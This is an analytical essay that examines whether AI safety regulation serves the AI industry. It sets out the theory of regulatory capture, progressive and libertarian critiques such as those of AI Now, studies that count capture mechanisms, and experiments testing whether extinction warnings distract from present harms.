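# The Progressive and Libertarian Arguments That AI Safety Regulation Serves the AI Industry

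## What is regulatory capture, and who says AI safety rules are an example of it?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the interests of the regulated industry rather than those of the public. Since 2023, critics on the left and right have accused the leading AI companies of attempting it. People at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have warned that advanced AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or human extinction, and many of them have asked governments for rules against those dangers. The critics think the companies stand to gain from both the warnings and the rules.

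Progressive and libertarian critics both describe AI safety rules as regulatory capture. The progressive critics argue that warnings about catastrophic risk protect corporate power and draw attention away from harms that companies already cause, and they want stricter regulation of a different kind. The libertarian critics argue that safety regulation protects established AI companies from start-ups and open competitors, and they want less regulation or none. Both groups borrow the word "capture" from economics and political science, where scholars have argued for decades about what it takes to prove it.

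### Where the idea comes from

Much of the theory goes back to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which then works "primarily for its benefit". He attacked the belief that governments regulate mainly to protect the public.

Stigler starts from the power to coerce, the one resource that the state has and firms lack. An industry can ask the state for cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fixed prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually rather have limits on new competitors than cash, because every newcomer would claim a share of a subsidy. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. The oil industry would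 have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that new refiners would have entered the market to claim a share of it.

Voters put up with this because they cannot study and vote on every such question, so they leave wide discretion to their representatives. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), a law professor's case for governing AI through ordinary common law, adds the economist Mancur Olson's point that a small group with a lot at stake organises better than a large public in which each person loses a little.

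Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His sweeping thesis has not aged especially well. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Later definitions vary a good deal in strictness. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the literature, gives two. In the broad one, capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which would include nearly all successful lobbying. In the narrow one, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. This narrow definition hardly fits the dispute over AI, which is mostly about how legislatures write new laws.

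The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss offer something more useful as a test. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, regulation is captured only if the industry's own intent and action consistently or repeatedly direct it away from the public interest. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
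2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted, with intent, to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Evidence that an industry benefits from a regulation, or had a motive for capture, is not enough to show that capture occurred. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's argument that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

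### The routes to capture

In Stigler's account, regulation serves an industry by keeping out new competitors. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American agency that controlled which airlines could fly which routes. Stigler observed that the board had not allowed any new trunk airline (a carrier on the main long-distance routes) to start up since its creation in 1938. In 1975 Donald Baker, an antitrust official at the Justice Department, told a Senate subcommittee that regulatory agencies with broad discretion had generally used it in favour of the firms they regulated. The United States later abolished the board. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting their standard, but they write that "proof remains elusive" on whether the airlines' own efforts caused the policy. Capture will be harder to prove for AI, where there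 have been only a few years of lobbying rather than thirty-odd years of closed entry.

An industry can also set the agenda by influencing which problems regulators consider. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, argues that the concentrated power of technology corporations affects how the public and policymakers understand AI safety, and so which risks get priority. Carpenter and Moss discuss a related idea, "cultural capture", in which regulators absorb the industry's assumptions and vocabulary until they find it hard to conceive of another approach. As with other kinds of capture, they count a change in the intellectual climate only if firms deliberately worked for it and it harmed the public.

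Control of information matters more in AI than in most industries because the companies hold so much of the expertise. Dickinson describes how officials who know they lack expertise can ask the dominant firms for it. The firms recommend their own internal practices as "best practices", and competitors with fewer resources or different designs then struggle to comply. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, likewise observes that capture need not be corrupt.

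Another route to capture is the "revolving door", the movement of staff between industry and government. Agencies hire from the industry because people there have the skills they need, and officials may go easy on a future employer. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later to become a vice president at a regulated company. They call capture plausible in cases like this but stress that this is far from proof. Dal Bó also reviews models in which an industry threatens officials instead of courting them.

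Any of these routes can lead to too much regulation or too little. Stigler worried about rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss argue that the more common problem in recent decades is what they call corrosive capture, where firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or dismantled. In the AI debate, libertarians mostly share Stigler's worry, while progressives mostly fear corrosive capture.

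### Who makes the charge

Progressive critics such as the AI Now Institute, which researches the power of technology companies, want lawmakers to address surveillance, labour conditions and discrimination before they address hypothetical disasters. The antimonopoly school, also called neo-Brandeisian after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, holds that law should limit concentrated private power even when it does not raise consumer prices. Its members ask whether each safety rule would further concentrate control of AI.

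Venture investors fund the start-ups that would have to comply, and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made their case in a widely read 2023 essay. Libertarians object more broadly to government direction of new technology. Dickinson holds a similar view. He thinks that fraud, injury and breach of contract are already unlawful whatever tool is used, and that new AI statutes turn "public fears into private moats". The populist right, made up of conservatives who distrust large technology companies, government and liberal institutions, has also taken up the charge of regulatory capture and directs it at all three.

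These groups overlap and disagree among themselves. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, warn against dividing everyone into those who care about present harms and those who care about future catastrophe. They find that both the left and the right include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

### What the rules would do, and what their advocates conceded

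The rules in dispute apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early proposal for such rules. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers, though being listed as an author did not mean that a person or their employer endorsed every claim. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

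A law needs a way to identify these models before anyone knows what they can do. The usual method is to set a threshold of revenue, training cost or computing power above which the law applies. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power. A high threshold spares small companies as long as powerful models stay expensive to build, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their scheme partly relied on that assumption.

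Safety rules are harder to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, though the training data and code may stay private. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that developers should be able to roll back a model quickly, for example by delaying open release until the model appeared sufficiently safe. Such a delay would seriously restrict a company whose business depends on open release.

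Licensing is the strictest option, requiring a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model, much as a drug maker needs approval before selling a medicine. The 2023 proposal considered licences for release, and possibly for training, but only for the highest-risk activities. It warned that licensing the AI systems that existed then could burden developers more than the danger justified.

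The same authors conceded much of what their opponents would later say. They wrote that licensing could centralise power in the companies that held the licences, and that even with expert regulators, "regulation can increase the power of incumbents". Because governments would need expertise that private companies held, they saw a continuing risk that the rules would favour industry "to the detriment of society". As remedies, they proposed subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, powers to act against abuses of market dominance, independent expertise, detailed input from academics and civil society, and waiting periods before former regulators could work for the firms they had regulated.

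The concession is a forecast about a regime that did not yet exist, so it cannot show that capture took place. It does show that the worry was not limited to people who wanted no rules. The paper itself could also be read as an instance of the information route, since employees of likely licence-holders helped to design the licences. That reading has some merit, but those employees also published the objection, which they would have had reason to omit if they were secretly trying to protect their companies from competition.

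### Four claims inside one charge

"AI safety is regulatory capture" bundles together at least four claims:

1. Companies issue catastrophic-risk warnings for their own gain (the motive claim).
2. The warnings shift attention away from other harms (the attention claim).
3. The resulting rules exclude competitors (the exclusion claim).
4. Companies write the rules (the authorship claim).

The motive claim is about states of mind, so good evidence for it would be private statements that contradict public ones, or warnings that stop as soon as they start to cost the speaker money. Bristow and colleagues point out that talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, attracts investors and helps with recruitment. But a sincere speaker gets those benefits too. And a company could exaggerate the danger to impress investors while legislators ignored its warnings, in which case the motive claim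 would be true and the other three false.

Testing the attention claim would mean looking at press coverage, legislative time and research money, and asking where they would have gone otherwise. The claim can be true without anyone scheming. Bristow and colleagues note that alarming stories earn news organisations readers and revenue, and that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without intending to.

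Compliance costs can exclude smaller competitors even when large firms did not write the rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from Sam Peltzman, an economist who built on Stigler's work. Proving a new drug safe and effective costs so much that large, established firms manage it far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, drove many smaller banks out of business. Regulation can also favor small existing firms, because they have more influence in politics than in the market, but firms that do not exist yet have no such influence. The oil quotas that Stigler studied were proportionally most generous to the smallest refiners, at 11.4 percent of their daily input against 3.8 percent for the largest.

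The evidence for the authorship claim consists of drafts, lobbying records, and the text of a bill before and after the companies saw it. If the companies did write the rules but made them too loose to bind anyone, start-ups would lose nothing, so the authorship claim would be true and the exclusion claim false. Progressives would still call this corrosive capture, though a libertarian might be fairly content with it.

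None of the four settles whether the risks are real. Established drug makers profit from rules that keep untested medicines off the market, but untested medicines can still kill people. Companies could also exploit a real danger as readily as an imaginary one. Carpenter and Moss use the term "weak capture" for the middle case, where special interests reduce the good that a regulation does but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Many critics believe that the warnings are false or wildly premature. They may be right, but they need a separate argument about what AI systems can do.

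## Why do AI Now and allied researchers say that warnings of AI catastrophe protect corporate power?

The AI Now Institute and its co-executive directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, gave the progressive version of the argument much of its current form. They argue that warnings of catastrophic risk strengthen the companies that issue them, and they mostly try to make this case without deciding whether the risks are real. In the introduction to its June 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, the institute writes that the industry's present course leads to a worse economic and political future "whether or not the technology even works well".

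The argument starts with who controls data, computing power and skilled staff. By AI Now's account, it became clear around 2012 that more data and computing power could substantially improve existing methods. A few large technology firms already had plenty of both, and they quickly hired the people who knew how to use them. The belief that bigger models are better has dominated the field since, and it benefits companies that can afford to build them. *2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) had already focused on concentrated power in April of that year, as "increasingly dire prognoses" about AI took over the headlines. Kak and Myers West wanted regulators and the public to take nothing about the technology, or the industry behind it, as given.

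These researchers argue that if warnings of catastrophe present AI as dangerous in ways that only its makers understand, governments will ask the makers what to do. The makers will then recommend rules for future systems but not for the products they already sell. The researchers also expect talk of immensely powerful AI to make the technology seem inevitable, so that few people ask whether anyone should build it. Debate will then focus on technical safeguards, with little discussion of who owns the systems and who has to work under them. A person could accept some of these claims and reject others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

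### Who counts as an expert

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The AI Now Institute describes this as self-regulation, based on the companies' claim that only they had the expertise to evaluate their own systems. It says that a year later the companies could point to internal testing but could not show that it had reduced any risk. They had also focused on dangers such as biological weapons and passed over privacy, copyright and the exploitation of workers and consumers.

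When the British government held its AI safety summit in November 2023, Kak said there had been a "complete industry capture of this conversation", a remark the AI Now Institute republished. She thought calling for regulation was not enough, because if the industry set the tone, the rules would entrench it further.

On this account, people who know the places where AI is used lose influence. Nurses want a say in how hospitals use it on patients, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. Press coverage seems to favour the companies too. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), cite an analysis of the *New York Times* in which 67 percent of quotations came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. They also report that journalists described industry insiders as "experts" and civil society representatives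 as "sceptics". But these figures cover AI reporting in general, and companies would probably dominate coverage of product launches even if nobody warned of extinction.

The AI Now Institute also points to the safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up to test advanced models. It says that companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic set many of the safety institutes' testing standards or helped to develop them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a government body needs a company's cooperation to test its unreleased model, and some cooperation is compatible with an honest test. Better evidence would be a rule that started out strong and grew weaker as companies worked on it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may be an example. Birhane and colleagues say that it lost strength at each stage of a drafting process in which industry took part,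 until its protections for human rights became optional. If so, companies got safeguards removed, but that does not depend on anyone having warned of catastrophe.

### Rules for models that nobody sells yet

In August 2023 Myers West drew attention to the wording of OpenAI's calls for regulation. The company always added a qualifier, she said in an interview that the AI Now Institute excerpted: it wanted rules for artificial general intelligence, or for models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". In her view companies know that regulation is probably coming and support the kinds that will head off something bolder. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a hypothetical AI that could match people across most intellectual work.)

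She had a point about the texts. The 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, some of them company employees, did warn against licensing the systems that existed then. But the vocabulary can also help a company with a product it already sells. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no model card (the customary document on a model's testing and limits), saying the model "isn't at the frontier". The AI Now Institute took this as a retreat from even the voluntary commitments of 2023.

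Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* applies the same criticism to governments. It notes that the mandate of Britain's official AI taskforce centred on extreme, hypothetical risks, and concludes that political attention everywhere is focused on future systems. The European Union's AI Act, another of its examples, fits this conclusion poorly. As the essay concedes, the Act does attempt to regulate present harms, and it gives only one section to the risks of the most general models.

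Thresholds also exempt existing products less than Myers West implied. A company that trains a model above the threshold usually plans to sell it, so a rule for "future" models applies to current ones within a year or two if it becomes law, though such rules often don't. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Much of the industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

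The AI Now Institute treats that fight as proof of bad faith. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Congress that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later his company was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. The charge of hypocrisy is plausible, but it fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because a company that wanted catastrophic-risk rules as a shield would have had every reason to welcome this one. The institute could reply that companies like to talk about such rules as long as nobody enacts them, and this may be the most defensible form of the claim. On this account, the warnings are a delaying tactic, and the result is corrosive capture, in which an industry ends up with too little regulation.

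### Why the technology seems inevitable

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of the 2025 report, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" and argues that a goal so large and vague can justify almost anything. If AGI will solve climate change, for instance, then a data centre's emissions hardly matter. The chapter cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who argued roughly that people are not organised to solve the problem, so it is a better bet to build the machines that will. Nobody has to explain how the machines would do it, and there is no agreed way to tell when AGI has arrived. One agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

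The institute argues that warnings about AI have the same effect as promises, because both assume the technology is enormously powerful. It quotes OpenAI's statement, in its 2015 founding announcement, that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. From this, investors learn that the product will be important either way, and governments learn that they had better not let a rival get there first. The institute thinks that warnings of catastrophe have fed the idea of an arms race with China and helped to justify increasingly aggressive export controls. It also thinks that they encourage people to adopt AI and have narrowed the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

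The institute gives little evidence that the warnings had these effects. It does not compare investment or adoption before and after a prominent warning, and both have had other obvious causes. Its reasoning also has a gap, because the claim that AI could kill everyone does not imply that someone will build it regardless. That conclusion requires the further premise that no company or country can be stopped, which many of those who issue warnings reject. People who campaign for a halt are clearly arguing that the technology is not inevitable. The institute's complaint does apply to executives who describe the danger and then argue that they should be the ones to build it.

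### What drops out of the debate

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* urges people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, which is tied to Microsoft's, is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. Debates about whether a particular system is safe don't address the question of power. They also tend to treat a great transformation as something that will happen to workers, when a warehouse worker or a nurse could help decide whether it happens and on what terms.

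In the chapter that sets out its agenda, the AI Now Institute objects that both "technically framed bias" and existential risk are often remote from people's material lives. So its objection is only partly about whether harms are present or future. An engineer who removes racial bias from a hiring program has dealt with a present harm, but the employer still decides whether to use the program and the applicant still cannot refuse it.

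The AI Now Institute goes further and says that in policy fights existential-risk concerns have often "eclipsed" material harms and moved attention away from enforcing existing law. The claim about attention is factual, and researchers have since run experiments on it. The institute's leading example offers evidence both for and against it. In a London speech at the time of the British summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called existential threats profound, then said that other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". She clearly felt a need to correct the agenda, but she was also able to discuss both kinds of threat.

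In 2023 companies claimed to want regulation, and Kak feared that they would get the kind they liked. By 2025 the Trump administration was treating regulation itself as a threat to American leadership, and warnings of catastrophe had become one of several narratives that the institute blamed for the industry's dominance, alongside the race with China and the claim that rules stifle innovation. The institute now complained that Republicans were targeting groups that wanted laws like SB 1047, which put it more or less on the same side as people whose warnings it thought harmful.

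### False, or merely misused?

Three researchers prominent in this literature support the argument in different ways. One is Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and is president of Signal, the messaging service. Kak and Myers West list her among the contributors to their 2023 report. Her 2021 essay "The Steep Cost of Capture", published before warnings of AI catastrophe became front-page news, is about who controls research. She wrote that companies own the tools and software that researchers depend on, so "they make the water in which AI research swims". Companies also sponsor doctoral students, fund joint grants and pay professors who keep their university titles. Her argument does not depend on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If it could, her argument would be a reason to want the danger studied by people the companies do not pay.

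Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, attacks the premise of these warnings. The AI Now Institute cites her among the scholars who dispute the basis of claims to AGI. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna recently wrote a book called *The AI Con* and an essay called *The Myth of AGI*. If AGI is a myth, then a runaway AGI is not a real danger, and a law written to prevent one is a waste of time.

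"The TESCREAL bundle", an essay by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces where the ambition came from. Its subtitle links AGI to eugenics and "the promise of utopia", and the acronym stands for a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism. Hanna and Bender recommend the essay as further reading, and Gebru founded the research institute where Hanna works. Explaining the ambition by ideology is slightly at odds with the claim about motive, since people committed to an ideology usually believe what they say.

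These positions imply very different policies. Someone who thinks companies misuse a real risk should want strict safety rules that the companies did not help write, while someone who thinks the risk is imaginary should want legislators to drop the subject. AI Now leans toward both positions. It says its case holds however well the technology works, but it also calls AGI a mythology and writes that catastrophic-risk warnings portray flawed systems as all-powerful.

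The institute bases its doubts about AGI partly on a survey of nearly 500 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Of those surveyed, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now a year and a half old, and models have improved a great deal since. Respondents who doubted that scaling would produce AGI could still expect another route to work, or fear systems that fall well short of AGI but are good at, say, designing pathogens.

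### Scientists with no company to protect

Many people who warn of catastrophe do not work for an AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and began to speak publicly about the dangers. Later that month he and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures would be hard to explain if the warnings were simply a corporate strategy.

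The AI Now Institute says that those most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. It cites an interview in which Hinton explained why he had come to fear the technology he helped to build. Hinton's research certainly sped up the industry's development, but it does not follow that his warnings did, and the argument is about the warnings.

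Whittaker's essay suggests a better answer, which is that academics may depend on companies for computing power, grants and their students' future jobs, so having "no stake" is a matter of degree. But if this dependence discredits people who warn of catastrophe, it could discredit their critics too. Birhane and colleagues point out that large technology companies sponsor the main conferences on algorithmic harm, including the one where they presented their paper. Nobody should dismiss the paper for that reason, or dismiss Bengio's warnings because of any similar dependence.

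Independent warnings seriously weaken the motive claim, at least as a general explanation of why people warn of AI catastrophe, though a company can still repeat a sincere scientist's warning for selfish reasons. They weaken the other claims less, because a warning can draw attention away from other subjects or give companies an opening to write the rules even if the person who first issued it was disinterested.

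### An attempt to count capture

The most systematic evidence on the industry's influence comes from Birhane and colleagues, who presented their study in June 2026. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They also read the literature on capture, including work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and drew up a list of mechanisms. They revised the list after trying it on 25 articles picked at random from 100 they had collected. Then they applied it to 75 Reuters articles from three periods: the months around the 2023 British summit and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, those around the 2024 summit in South Korea, and those around the 2025 summit in Paris.

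The finished taxonomy has 27 mechanisms in five categories.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Revolving door, officials with a stake in a company they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through an industry consortium |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws |
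| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Hype, sponsored research, "ethics washing" |

Two researchers separately read each article, chose mechanisms from the list, copied out the supporting passages and described in their own words any narrative that served to justify capture. Initially, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. Each pair then discussed its disagreements and dropped any label the two could not agree on. This is a legitimate method, but the final figures reflect negotiated judgements, and another team might well have reached different ones.

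After these discussions the team had 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the hand-collected articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. Only 11 articles contained none. The most common categories were influence on public discourse and elusion of law, which covered breaches and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-collected articles and 3 percent of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door in 24 percent and 5 percent. The results therefore depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying may be rare in the Reuters articles only because it happens out of reporters' sight.

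The researchers found narratives that justified capture in 49 articles and sorted them into 11 recurring types. The most common was "Regulation stifles innovation," which appeared in 16 percent of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 percent. Appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness were also common. None of the 11 types is a warning of catastrophe, even though the Reuters sample included the months around the British summit, when such warnings were at the top of the agenda.

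The warnings may still have played a part. The researchers recorded only narratives that they took to justify capture, and they could have classified an exaggerated warning as hype or as ethics washing, which includes posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action. But the companies in these articles mostly argued against rules, and the taxonomy has an entry for companies that play down the harms of AI but none for companies that play up the danger. The study therefore fits the progressive fear of corrosive capture much better than the theory that companies frighten governments into regulating.

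Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a regulation. Carpenter and Moss require proof that industry action moved policy away from the public interest, and by that standard a count of mechanisms shows attempts at most. Some entries are not obviously attempts at capture either. A company that ignores a privacy law, for example, has broken the law without influencing its content. The counts alone do not justify the paper's closing request that policymakers treat capture as an emergency, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

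### What these critics want

The institute's programme follows from its distrust of corporate expertise. According to NISO's *AI Now 2023 Landscape Report (Policy)* (2023), the institute called in 2023 for strategies that would make companies show that they are doing no harm, instead of leaving the public and regulators to find the harm afterwards. It also urged allies to notice when industry had made a policy ineffective and to change course. infoDOCKET's *AI Now Institute Releases 2023 Landscape Report* (2023) says that some popular policies do so little about power that reformers should abandon them.

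Bright-line rules are central to the plan. They ban a practice outright, so nobody has to assess case by case whether a company has managed the risk. The AI Now Institute would ban the use of AI to detect emotions, deny health insurance claims or replace public school teachers, and would bar companies from using surveillance data to set prices or wages. It prefers such rules to audits and risk assessments because they are easy to administer. An agency needs much less of the industry's knowledge to enforce a ban than to judge a safety report, so a ban removes one of the usual ways an industry captures its regulator.

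Other proposals would make the largest technology firms sell their cloud businesses and bar cloud companies from competing in the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Another would require a company that trained a model on unlawfully obtained data to delete both the model and the data, a remedy the Federal Trade Commission has already used. The AI Now Institute also objects to SB 813, a California bill that it says would let companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defence against lawsuits.

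The AI Now Institute puts at least as much hope in organised workers as in legislators. In the institute's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, Kak says that government policy will not succeed unless people build power from below. The institute points to nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, who stopped the introduction of a system that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. It also points to a public-sector union in Pennsylvania that negotiated a board of workers to oversee the state's use of generative AI.

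Data centres give local communities similar leverage over the industry, because companies have to build them somewhere. The institute wants governments to stop or slow new construction until there are protections for the environment and people's electricity bills. It proposes ending or capping state tax breaks, requiring quarterly public reports on water and energy use, and limiting power consumption where the grid is strained. Local campaigns in the Netherlands and Chile have already led to pauses in construction.

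Some of this programme would please the people whose warnings the institute criticises. The institute calls for independent testing throughout a model's life, and it would keep foundation models out of nuclear facilities and other safety-critical settings until they had passed traditional safety-engineering tests. It also rejects broad exemptions for any class of developer or user. Catastrophic-risk bills such as SB 1047 use a threshold to exempt small companies, whereas a ban on emotion detection would apply equally to companies of every size.

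## Do warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

The AI Now Institute writes that worries about extinction have "eclipsed" material harms. This is a causal claim, and it is true only if discrimination, fraud and lost jobs now get less attention than they would have if nobody had warned of catastrophe. It doesn't follow from the amount of attention catastrophe gets, which might have come from subjects unrelated to AI, or from the neglect of some present harm, which may have begun before anyone mentioned extinction.

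Warnings of catastrophe seem more likely to distract legislators and funders than the public, because legislatures have limited committee time and foundations have limited money, while people can worry about several things at once. The best experiments, however, have studied the public.

### What the experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and nobody took part twice.

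Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. This question turned out to mix capability with likelihood, so participants in the second experiment instead rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. Those in the third rated capability, likelihood and significance. If the extinction headlines distracted people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

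| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
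| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(A P value measures how easily chance alone could produce an effect at least this large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment matters here because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of those would probably look true by luck.)

Six of the seven results on immediate harms go against the distraction claim, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, found a small effect in the opposite direction, so the drop may well have been due to chance. Even so, the paper's title is stronger than its results support. Hoes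 was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that the discussion of long-term risks is not "automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The extinction headlines had limited success even in convincing people of the risk of extinction. In the third experiment, respondents rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If that is right, the warnings are unlikely to have drawn much public attention away from other issues.

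Reading five headlines is a poor substitute for years of news coverage. The main questions also let people rate every harm as a serious concern, so they could express more concern about one without expressing less about another.

### From opinion to the legislative calendar

Bills compete for limited committee time. Legislators hear from executives, scientists, lobbyists and their own staff as well as voters, so their agenda could shift towards catastrophe even if public opinion did not change. Voters could also become distracted while a discrimination bill that was already advancing still passed.

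*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, makes a similar distinction. It takes the experiments as evidence that warnings of catastrophe do not simply distract individuals from present harms, but considers the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention an open question. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

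*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of the warnings, notes that people discussed the risk of human extinction from AI in the White House and Downing Street and from the president's lectern in the European Parliament. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

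### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the distraction argument its most careful treatment in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct it from popular sources, including a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and remarks by Timnit Gebru. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

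In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate public debate on policy while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write proposals about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true.

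Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. Similarly, they argue that the warnings aren't needed to explain executives' influence, since executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, usually while playing down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did. These are good objections to the causal claim, but executives who already had influence may still have found the warnings useful.

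Swoboda and colleagues' reply on how companies frame the debate is weaker. They point out that Google withdrew its Gemini image generator in February 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which shows that companies do respond to present harms that embarrass them. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. But a company could silence its staff about particular dangers and still talk publicly about hypothetical ones.

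Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also addressed bias, fraud and job displacement. These examples are better evidence of what became law than of what politicians paid attention to, because California's legislators spent time on SB 1047 even though Newsom vetoed it.

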